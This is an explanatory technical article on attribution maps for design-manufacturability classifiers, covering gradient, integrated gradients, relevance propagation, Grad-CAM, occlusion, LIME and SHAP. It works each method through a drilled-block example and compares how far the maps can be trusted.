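# Using attribution maps to explain a classifier's rejection of a design, and how far the maps can be trusted

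## What a rejection tells a designer and what an attribution map adds

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heatmap laid over a machine-learning model's input to show which parts most influenced the output. In engineering design, the input is a drawing of, for example, a machine part or a chip layout. The model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort designs into those a factory could make and those it could not. Its output does not include a reason for a rejection, so engineers compute an attribution map afterwards to show the designer at least where to look.

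Traditionally, a design engineer works out what a part must do, a manufacturing engineer reviews whether the workshop can make it, and the design goes back and forth between them. Balu, Ghadai and colleagues (2017), in *A Machine-Learning Framework for Design for Manufacturability*, blame this loop for long development times and higher costs. They wanted designers to get feedback while still drawing. The design phase determines around 70% of a product's manufacturing cost, according to Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021) in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*.

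### From a design to a verdict

A classifier takes in a design as a long list of numbers and computes a single number, the rejection score, which is higher for designs that are more likely to fail the check. It rejects the design if the score is above a threshold. The score depends on a large set of internal weights. During training, a program runs labelled designs through the classifier, compares each score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on thousands of designs, the classifier can score designs it wasn't trained on.

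*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini, 2026) presents a classifier of this sort for drilled and milled blocks. It computes the probability that a workshop can make the block, so a high score is good, the opposite of a rejection score. It rejects every block that scores below 0.5, though a cautious firm could set the threshold higher. A block at 0.49 and a block at 0.004 get the same verdict. Because one number covers the whole design, it can also be hard to tell a block with one mistake from a block with four by the score alone.

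Some verdicts are wrong. Ballegeer, Van Camp and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation on sheet metal*, trained classifiers to predict whether a sheet-metal part would collide with the tools that bend it. The best one was right about 81% of the time, on data where guessing would be right half the time. Presumably some of its errors were false rejections, in which it rejected a design that had nothing wrong with it.

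Suppose a metal block 4.0 inches thick has two blind holes (holes that stop inside the metal), each 0.5 inch in diameter. Hole A is 2.0 inches deep, four times its diameter, and hole B is 3.0 inches deep, six times its diameter. Long thin drills tend to bend and to clog with chips, so machinists limit how deep a hole may go for its diameter. *Learning localized features in 3D CAD models for manufacturability analysis* (Ghadai, Balu and colleagues, 2018) uses the common rule that a blind hole's depth should be less than five times its diameter, so hole A passes and hole B fails.

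The block has only one fault, because it meets all their other rules. The metal around a hole must be at least half as thick as the hole's diameter, and the metal beneath it must be thicker than that. Half the diameter of these holes is a quarter of an inch. Hole B has an inch of metal under it, and both holes are well away from the edges and from each other. A classifier that has learned the rules gives the block a high rejection score, from which the designer learns only that the block has failed.

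### What the classifier receives

A classifier can receive the same block in quite different forms. Balu and colleagues divide the space around a part into small cubes called voxels and record whether each one lies inside or outside the material. A grid with 64 voxels along each side has 262,144 of them. If such a grid spans a five-inch cube, hole B is about six voxels wide and 38 deep, which is coarse. Deylami and colleagues estimate that a hole must be at least four voxels across to show up at all and at least sixteen to keep its size and shape. They put a grid fine enough for small features at 256 voxels to a side, or more than 16 million in total.

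They dropped the picture and represented each design as a row in a table that lists block length, hole diameter, hole depth, hole position and the tolerances on each. Ballegeer's group instead treats a part as a graph, in which each face of the solid is a point and each edge shared by two faces is a link.

Classifiers usually take chip layouts as images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Location is All You Need*, describe clips about 1,200 nanometres on a side, with pixels set to 1 for metal and 0 for background. They prefer a graph here too, so they slice the metal shapes into rectangles and record each rectangle's corners and the gaps between neighbours.

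The form of the input limits what an explanation can point at. A map over voxels can mark a region of the block, and attributions over a table can mark "hole depth" or "hole diameter", but neither has an entry for the ratio of depth to diameter, which is what is wrong with hole B.

### Why anyone trains a classifier for this

Checking the ratio of a drilled hole takes one line of code, so the two-hole block hardly needs a neural network. But to find out whether a milling cutter can reach every surface of a part, a geometric program has to test for collisions all over it, which can take hours on intricate parts, according to *DeepMill* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's network marks the unreachable areas in 0.04 seconds on average and agrees with the geometric method on 94.7% of them.

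The same problem is worse in chip design. A hotspot is a place in a layout that is likely to print with a defect. Simulating the printing process finds hotspots accurately, but Wang and colleagues call simulation almost impractical in the early design loop, where a designer wants to try a change and see the result. A faster method compares the layout with a library of known bad patterns, but *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method misses patterns that are not in the library. Even small changes in the spacing between two pieces of metal can make a sound layout faulty. A trained classifier is fast and can generalise to new patterns. *Bridging HSD and Mask Optimization via Domain-crossing Masked Layout Modeling* (2025) therefore places the classifier before the simulation, early enough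 for the design team to alter a suspect region.

Other faults aren't covered by any written rule. Schönhof and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could grip a part, turn it the right way round and separate it from a heap of others. Small changes to a part can determine whether the line needs a simple vibrating feeder, at roughly €5,000, or a camera-guided robot, at around €200,000. Automation experts can judge this by eye but have trouble explaining how, so the researchers interviewed them and used their ratings of some 200 parts as labels. Ghadai and colleagues suggest that a firm could likewise train a classifier on records of its past manufacturing attempts. Ballegeer and colleagues object that even where rules exist, they are rigid and take a lot of work to maintain.

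The evidence that a classifier is fast is stronger than the evidence that it can learn unwritten rules. In the drilling studies by Ghadai's and Deylami's groups, the labels came from written rules that the researchers had programmed, so the classifiers were relearning known rules. This is a sensible research method because it gives a right answer to check against, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier can detect a fault no one has managed to define.

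What counts as a fault also depends on the workshop. *BenDFM* (2026), a dataset of 20,000 bent sheet-metal parts, distinguishes properties of the part alone from those that depend on the available tools. It also distinguishes between parts that cannot be made and parts that are only awkward to make. Deylami's classifier rejects a pocket with sharp inner corners because a rotating cutter cannot produce them, but a shop that cuts metal with electric sparks could make the same pocket.

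### What an attribution is

An attribution is a number given to one part of an input for its share in the model's output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, distinguish global methods, which give each feature one number for the model as a whole, from local methods, which give it a new number for every input. A designer with a rejected design needs a local method. An attribution map shows the numbers as colours over the design. The map is post-hoc, meaning that software computes it from a finished model that wasn't built to be explainable. Methods compute attributions in very different ways and can disagree.

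The idea of an attribution map comes from work on photographs. Sun and colleagues show a picture of a pen and a watch. The heatmap for "pen" covers the pen and the heatmap for "watch" covers the watch, so anyone can see that the maps make sense. But a designer looks at a map because he does not know what is wrong with his design, so he cannot easily tell a good map from a bad one.

On the two-hole block, an attribution map could at best highlight the area around hole B. That would help by narrowing the search from the whole block to one hole, but it wouldn't show whether the problem is the hole's depth, width or position. Schönhof and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own maps, which highlight the regions that influenced the network's output but leave the user to work out why.

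### Three questions about one rejection

A designer with a rejected part and a heatmap may want to find the model cause, the design fault, or a repair. The model cause is a portion of the input that, if altered, would change the classifier's verdict. The design fault is the property that makes the part fail in practice, regardless of what the classifier computes. A repair is a change the designer can make to remove the fault. For the two-hole block and a well-trained classifier, the model cause is hole B, the design fault is the hole's ratio of 6, and a repair is any change that brings the hole within the rules and leaves the part fit for its job.

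What a designer needs to know about a rejection depends on what he means to do next. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes contesting a decision from acting on it. A designer who suspects a false rejection has to know what the classifier responded to, so he needs a faithful map, one that marks the features that caused the verdict and little else. A designer who believes the verdict and wants a part he can send to the workshop needs to know what is wrong with the design and how to fix it, which depends on the drills and the metal rather than on the classifier.

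An attribution map can accurately show what the classifier relied on and still mislead a designer about what is wrong with the design. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model adjusts the reading for the patient's age. Changing only the age therefore changes the prediction, and an attribution that marks age as important is accurate about the model. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that age is associated with the disease.

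It can be hard to tell whether this has happened. When Sun's group applied a standard heatmap method to earlier hotspot detectors, the highlighted areas were far from the defects that simulation had found. The mismatch alone does not show whether the detectors were responding to the wrong bits of metal or the heatmaps misrepresented detectors that were working properly.

The reverse error is easier to miss because the map looks right. Suppose a classifier never learned the ratio rule and instead rejects any block whose hole depths add up to more than 4.5 inches. The two-hole block fails because its total is 5.0 inches. A map that highlighted only hole B would send the designer to the correct hole but misrepresent the classifier, which counts every inch of hole A just as heavily. Filling in hole A would reduce the total to 3.0 inches, and the block would pass with hole B unchanged.

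Even a map that is roughly right about both the model and the fault may not show a change the designer can make. Deylami and colleagues worked through a block with one pocket and one hole, deliberately designed with many beginners' mistakes. At one stage the attributions highlighted the block's width, which, combined with the pocket's width and position, made a wall too thin. The thin wall was a real fault, as a part they machined at this stage came out badly distorted. But the raw stock fixed the block's width, and the pocket had to keep its width, so they moved the pocket, which thickened the wall from 1 mm to 7 mm.

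The probability of being makeable went from 0.132 to 0.130. Anyone judging the change by the score would have concluded that it was useless and might have undone it. The score barely changed because the block still had another fault, a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, with the same depth-to-width ratio of 6 as hole B. Cutting the depth to 20 mm raised the probability to 0.769, and the block passed. This is a single part, and the people who interpreted the attributions had planted the mistakes themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how another designer would have fared.

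A design's score can also improve while its fault remains. König and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a classifier to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, judging partly by symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is just as infectious as before. They call a change in the verdict "acceptance" and a change in the real condition "improvement", and point out that many methods for recommending changes aim only at acceptance. Filling in hole A to satisfy the classifier that adds up depths gains acceptance without improvement, because the machinist still has to drill a hole six times as deep as it is wide.

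## How attribution maps are computed

Some methods for computing an attribution map work backwards through a neural network's calculations, from the rejection score to the voxels or pixels. This usually takes little compute but requires access to the network's internals. Other methods change the design, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. These methods work on any classifier but can take thousands of runs.

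The two-hole block is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier reads only the depth-to-diameter ratio of each hole, $r_A = 4$ and $r_B = 6$, and computes the rejection score

$$S = \max(0, r_A - 5) + \max(0, r_B - 5)$$

Each term is zero until its hole reaches the limit of 5, then grows with the excess. The score is 0 + 1 = 1, and all of it comes from hole B. The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks, so this formula is a very small network.

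### The gradient, alone and times the input

The gradient of the score with respect to one input, $\partial S / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) mapped this gradient for photographs, and credited David Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near any one image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. Training software already computes gradients by backpropagation, which works from the output back to the input. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel.

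On the block, raising $r_B$ from 6 to 6.1 raises the score by 0.1, so hole B gets a value of 1. Raising $r_A$ from 4 to 4.1 doesn't change the score, so hole A gets 0.

The gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A hole with a ratio of 20 would also get 1, although it would add 15 to the score. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the value of the input, $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Hole B now gets 6 × 1 = 6, which is six times the entire score. The estimate extends the slope at 6 down to a ratio of 0, which would take the score to −5, but the score stops falling at 0 once the ratio reaches 5. Hole A still gets 0.

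The plain gradient and gradient times input are both still in use. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) describes the plain gradient as widely used for image classifiers but notes that its maps are often noisy and unstable. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) includes gradient times input among the ten methods it compares.

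### Integrated gradients and the capped score

Many classifiers have outputs that level off. Suppose the score cannot exceed 1, and the designer narrows hole B from 0.5 to 0.375 inch, which raises its ratio to 8. The two terms now add up to 3, so the score is capped at 1. Changing $r_B$ slightly does not change the score, so its gradient and its gradient times input are both 0. But hole B causes the entire score, because filling it would bring the score to 0. The designer would get a blank map for a block with the highest possible rejection score.

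Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same shape as their example. Their function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

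$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of zero for both ratios, the capped score rises only while $r_B$ goes from 5 to 6. That is one eighth of the path from 0 to 8, and the slope there is 1, so hole B's attribution is 8 × 1/8 = 1. For the original block, with no cap and $r_B = 6$, the score rises over the last sixth of the path, so hole B's attribution is 6 × 1/6 = 1. Hole A's ratio never passes 5, so its attribution is 0 in both cases.

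The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the design's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. In a network with a single layer, the score is some function $H$ of a weighted sum of the inputs. Bhusal and colleagues show that integrated gradients then divides the change in score among the inputs in proportion to each one's weighted distance from the baseline. The plain gradient instead multiplies every weight by the slope of $H$ at the design, so it is zero wherever $H$ is flat.

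The software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Too few steps can miss the cause altogether. With five equal steps on the capped block, the software tests hole B at ratios of 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. None of these lies between 5 and 6, so the result is 0. A hundred steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions and using more steps if the total differs from the one completeness requires.

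### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself, which they call relevance, and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule is

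$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's bias, a constant that it adds to the sum. The aim is to conserve relevance, so that every layer's total equals the score, but biases take or supply a share.

On the block with a ratio of 6, the neuron for hole B has a relevance of 1. The hole contributes 6 and the bias contributes −5, for a total of 1. The rule therefore gives hole B 6/1 × 1 = 6 and the bias −5. Gradient times input also gave hole B 6. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same result in networks built from straight-line pieces such as ReLUs, provided the denominator includes the bias.

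Bach and colleagues noticed that the fraction can become huge when $z_j$ is close to zero. They suggested adding a small constant to the denominator, or treating positive and negative contributions separately. The notation of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) writes the separated version, the αβ-rule, as

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

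where the plus and minus signs mark the sizes of the positive and negative parts, biases included in the denominators. With α = 1 and β = 0, hole B gets 6/6 × 1 = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1 it gets 2, and the bias gets −1. The same network and the same block thus yield 6, 1 or 2, depending on a setting that the user picks. Bach and colleagues are open about this: they define the method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy.

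The cap on the score can also make layer-wise relevance propagation miss hole B, although Sundararajan and colleagues count it among the methods that get past flat regions by taking large steps. Suppose the network computes the capped score as 1 − ReLU(1 − u), where u is the uncapped score. At u = 3 the inner neuron outputs zero, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and hole B receives none under any of these rules. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by comparing each neuron's output with its output on a reference input, and gives hole B an attribution of 1.

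Computing a map takes about one forward and one backward pass, but the software needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network. Transformers, which many newer image models use, break conservation because they weight parts of the input against each other, and those weights depend on the input. *HiLRP* (2026) holds the weights fixed, adjusts the backward rules for other layers, and then computes gradient times input in a single backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, so that nobody has to write new ones for each architecture, and applies them to models with up to billions of parameters. Researchers are still developing the method ten years after its first paper.

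### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image. Each filter's responses across the image form a feature map, a coarse picture of where that filter's pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) build their heatmap from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which they chose as the best compromise between detailed position and meaningful patterns.

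The software computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ and averages the gradients within each map to get a single weight $g_k$. It adds the feature maps together using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k g_k A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The result is as coarse as the feature maps, 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so the software enlarges it to the size of the input by interpolation. The procedure needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

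The two-number classifier has no feature maps, so this example uses a network with two, each with one cell over hole A and one over hole B. The first map responds to deep holes, with activations of 0.2 over A and 1.0 over B. The second responds to thick metal beneath a hole, with activations of 1.0 over A and 0.5 over B. If the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.3 respectively, the total over hole A is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.2, which becomes 0. The total over hole B is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the enlarged heatmap is bright there.

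The averaging discards information about where the gradients were high or low. The 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0 over hole A and 1 over hole B, or the reverse, and the heatmap would be identical. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell without averaging the gradients first.

Grad-CAM also works on voxel grids, where the feature maps are three-dimensional. It is still a standard baseline. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *ShapBPT*, and Domeniconi and colleagues tested several methods derived from it.

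### Occlusion

The most direct way to find out whether part of a design matters is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". As a formula, the attribution of a patch $P$ is

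$$S(x) - S(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced})$$

For the block, the natural replacement is solid metal. Filling hole B lowers the score from 1 to 0, so hole B gets an attribution of 1. Filling hole A doesn't change the score, so hole A gets 0. The capped block with a ratio of 8 has the same attributions, because occlusion makes a large change to the design and doesn't depend on the score's slope at the original design.

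Each position of the patch requires one run of the classifier. On a grid with 64 voxels to a side, cubes of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels laid edge to edge need 512 runs. Using a single-voxel patch would take 512 times as many runs and be nearly useless, because hole B takes up about 1,200 voxels and filling one of them hardly changes the hole's depth or diameter.

Occlusion fails when two faults are each enough to cause a rejection. If holes A and B both have a ratio of 8 under the capped score, filling either one leaves the score at 1 because of the other. Both holes get an attribution of 0, so the designer sees a blank map for a design with two bad holes.

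Researchers also use occlusion as a reference for other maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions. This was higher than the correlation for the older methods they tried, but still low, so the two methods could give a designer noticeably different maps. In 2026 Domeniconi and colleagues still masked parts of images to score attribution maps, and LIME and SHAP are also based on masking regions.

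### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cover many parts at once, in random combinations, and fit a simple model to the results. For an image, their method LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It creates thousands of copies in which a random selection of superpixels is greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model $g$, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

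$$\min_g \; \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\big(S(z') - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is covered, $\pi$ is the weight for resemblance, and $\Omega$ limits the number of parts in the explanation. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of part $i$.

The two-hole block has four combinations of present and filled holes. The score is 1 when hole B is present and 0 when it is filled, regardless of hole A. A linear model fits these scores perfectly, with a weight of 1 for hole B and 0 for hole A.

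The time needed to compute a map depends on the classifier. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. A prediction from Inception, a large image network of the time, took around 10 minutes. They also point out that covering patches cannot explain every prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the tint is everywhere.

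Rashid and colleagues describe LIME as still popular although it lacks theoretical guarantees. One gap is that LIME's linear fit may not match the classifier's score for the design being explained. Suppose both holes have a ratio of 8 under the capped score. The score is then 0 with both holes filled and 1 in the other three cases. A linear fit that weights all four cases equally has a constant of 0.25 and gives each hole 0.5, so it predicts 1.25 for the actual block, while the classifier's score is 1.

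### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley's solution to a problem in game theory, from 1953, removes that mismatch. He wanted to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members when what each one adds depends on who is already there. For a design, the members are its parts. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $T$ are present and replacements stand in for the rest. The Shapley value of part $i$, out of $M$ parts, is

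$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(M - |T| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

This is the average amount that part $i$ adds to the score over all orders in which the parts could arrive. With two bad holes under the cap, whichever arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 1/2. On the original block, hole B adds 1 in either order and hole A adds 0.

Several groups had applied Shapley values to predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these methods and others, LIME among them, into one framework, which they named SHAP. They showed that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if it drops the limit on complexity and weights a sample with $k$ of the $M$ parts present by

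$$\pi = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M - k)}$$

The weight is infinite when all parts are present or all are absent, which forces the linear model to match the score exactly in those two cases. In the example, this constraint lowers the total from 1.25 to 1. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP.

The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of parts. With $M$ parts there are $2^M$ subsets, so 20 parts require more than a million scores. Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Software therefore samples subsets or groups pixels into regions. Rashid and colleagues call SHAP one of the most widely used methods for images, and they tested it with limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Their software divides the image into large regions and keeps splitting whichever region has the highest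 attribution.

The table gives hole B's attribution on the original block, on the capped block with a ratio of 8, and on the capped block with both holes at 8. Grad-CAM is missing because it needs feature maps.

| Method | Work per map | Ratio 6, no cap | Ratio 8, cap | Both holes at 8, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
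| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 20–300 gradient computations | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 run per patch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | often thousands of runs | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | up to $2^M$ runs | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

### Choosing a baseline

Attributions from integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all depend on what replaces a missing part of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own, such as a solid block when the design is a drilled one. A different baseline can reverse an attribution's sign. If the baseline is a typical rejected block whose second hole has a ratio of 7, integrated gradients gives hole B an attribution of (6 − 7) × 1 = −1. The negative number is correct because hole B is less bad than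 the baseline's hole, but a designer would be wrong to conclude from it that hole B is fine.

With voxels, the baseline also determines which parts of the design can receive a nonzero attribution. Suppose the grid stores metal as 1 and air as 0. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero wherever the design equals the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, the usual default, every voxel inside a hole gets exactly 0, and only metal can receive a nonzero attribution. If the baseline is a solid block instead, only the holes can. Gradient times input also assigns 0 to every voxel in a hole. Likewise, in an image of a chip layout, an empty baseline gives the gap between two wires zero attribution, even if the design was rejected because that gap is too narrow.

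Replacing part of a design can also create one unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs produce artefacts in Shapley values. For example, a solid cube over the mouth of hole B leaves a sealed cavity inside the metal, which no drill could make, and the score could go up instead of down. Integrated gradients has a related weakness because the hole's voxels have a value of 0.5 halfway along its path, which is neither metal nor air.

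SHAP replaces missing values with values from other examples. Lundberg and Lee define $v(T)$ as the expected score given the known features $T$. To compute this, software often assumes that the features are independent, so it may combine the depth of one part's hole with the diameter of another's.

### The class and the sign

A classifier that sorts designs into accepted and rejected can have a map for each verdict. When there is a single rejection score, explaining acceptance means reversing its sign, which Selvaraju and colleagues do for Grad-CAM by negating the gradients. In the example with two feature maps, the weights become −0.5 and 0.3. Hole B's total is now negative, so it disappears from the map, while hole A gets 0.2 because of the thick metal beneath it. A designer who mistook this map for the rejection map would look at hole A, which is sound.

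The map also depends on whether the software explains the score or the probability computed from it. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. Probabilities also level off, much like the capped score. If an S-shaped function produces the probability p, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a block with p = 0.49 and 0.004 for one with p = 0.004. The second block's gradient map is therefore about 60 times fainter for the same slopes in the score. Most software rescales each map to its own brightest point, which hides this difference but also makes a barely rejected block look as bad as a firmly rejected one.

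Simonyan and colleagues drew the absolute value of the gradient, and for colour images kept only the largest value across the colour channels. Grad-CAM discards negative totals. In layer-wise relevance propagation, positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it, so a map can show the two in different colours. Taking absolute values removes that distinction. Rashid and colleagues took absolute values for two gradient-based methods because the resulting maps scored better in their tests, but a designer could not then tell metal that counts towards rejection from metal that counts against it.

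### The layer and the unit

Grad-CAM can compute a map from any convolutional layer. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the last layers of common networks have only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, while an early layer may have 56 × 56. For a chip clip about 1,200 nanometres wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 map would span roughly 170 nanometres, which could cover several wires and the gaps between them. Early layers give finer maps but respond to simple edges and textures, so their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply early maps by later ones to combine them.

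The unit of attribution is the piece of the design that receives a number. It can be a voxel or pixel, a patch, a polygon in a chip layout, or a named feature in a table. Rashid and colleagues compared rectangular patches with regions that their software built by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. For the same number of runs, the merged regions followed the outlines of objects better. Twenty people ranked four kinds of map by how helpful they seemed, placing the merged regions first in 51% of cases and the rectangles first in 6%. These rankings measured preference, and the images were ordinary photographs. For chip layouts, the polygon is the obvious unit because designers move polygons, and the explainer APPLE assigns its attributions to them.

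Named features are easier to read than patches, but they can divide one fault among several features. Suppose the classifier receives hole B's depth $D = 3.0$ and diameter $d = 0.5$ instead of their ratio, and computes $\max(0, D/d - 5)$. The score is still 1. The gradient is 2 for depth and −12 for diameter, per inch. The signs show that a shallower or wider hole would lower the score. Taking absolute values would remove that information and make diameter look six times as important as depth. Gradient times input gives 6 for depth and −6 for diameter, which add up to 0 even though this hole causes the entire rejection.

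How Shapley values divide the same fault between depth and diameter depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a hole 2.0 inches deep and 0.5 inch wide, depth gets 1 and diameter gets 0. If it is 3.0 inches deep and 1.0 inch wide, diameter gets 1 and depth gets 0. If it is 2.0 inches deep and 1.0 inch wide, changing either dimension alone to its value in the rejected block keeps the ratio below 5, so each gets 1/2. All three baselines pass the rule, and the classifier and the rejected block are the same in each case.

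## A classifier that rejects parts with undrillable holes

The rules for the two-hole block come from a system that Aditya Balu, Sambit Ghadai, Adarsh Krishnamurthy, Soumik Sarkar and colleagues developed at Iowa State University between 2016 and 2018. They trained a neural network to reject parts with holes that are hard to drill, and computed an attribution map to show the designer which hole caused the rejection. Deylami and colleagues credit this work as the foundation for later neural networks that assess machined parts from their shape.

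### The rules and the parts

A part passes if its hole meets four rules. Three of them applied to the two-hole block. They limit a blind hole's ratio of depth to diameter to 5, and set a minimum thickness for the metal around the hole and for the metal beneath it. The fourth rule allows a ratio of almost 10 for a hole that goes through the part, because a machinist can drill it from both sides. Balu and colleagues explain that a long drill loses accuracy and can break under the load, and that thin walls tend to collapse during machining.

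These rules are closer to good practice than to physical limits. Deylami and colleagues, who use a similar ratio rule, admit that a workshop can drill a hole 5 mm wide and 30 mm deep, although guidelines advise against it. In *BenDFM*'s terms, this fault depends on the workshop, whereas no machine can cut a sealed cavity inside a block of solid metal. If a classifier receives only the part's shape, its labels include assumptions about the workshop.

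Ghadai and colleagues at Iowa State used a program to generate blocks and cylinders that fit inside a five-inch cube, each with one hole in one face. The holes are 0.1 to 1.0 inch wide and 0.5 to 5.0 inches deep, in steps of 0.1 inch. About 800,000 such parts are possible. The group generated 9,531 of them and labelled each one using the four rules. They trained the network on three quarters of these parts and used the rest to choose settings such as the number of filters.

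For the main test they generated another 675 parts, 408 of which met the rules. The holes were 1.1 to 1.5 inches wide, wider than any in the training data, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising examples. But these widths seem to have removed the best-known rule, the ratio rule, from the test. In a five-inch cube, a hole at least 1.1 inches wide can be at most 4.5 times as deep as it is wide, so it can't break that rule. If the test parts fitted the same cube as the training parts, every faulty one had too little metal around or beneath its hole. The test accuracy then wouldn't measure how well the network detects faults like hole B's.

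### The network and 3D-GradCAM

The network receives each part as a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, each about 0.08 inch wide, so the narrowest holes are barely one voxel across. Deylami and colleagues estimate that a hole on this grid would have to be 0.31 inch wide to show up and 1.25 inches wide to keep its shape, which is wider than any of the training holes.

A voxel that records only metal or air doesn't show whether it lies on a surface, so the group trained a second network with the surface normal added to each voxel. A normal is the direction that points straight out of a surface. The program stores it as three numbers, which are zero for any voxel away from a surface. This gives the network four numbers per voxel, or just over a million per part.

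In the 2018 version, the network has three convolutional layers with 8, 12 and 16 filters. The filters are 8 cells wide in the first layer, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. After each of the first two layers, a pooling step merges every 2 × 2 × 2 block of cells into one by keeping the largest value. A layer of 128 neurons then combines the results from the whole part, and a final neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the part is rejected.

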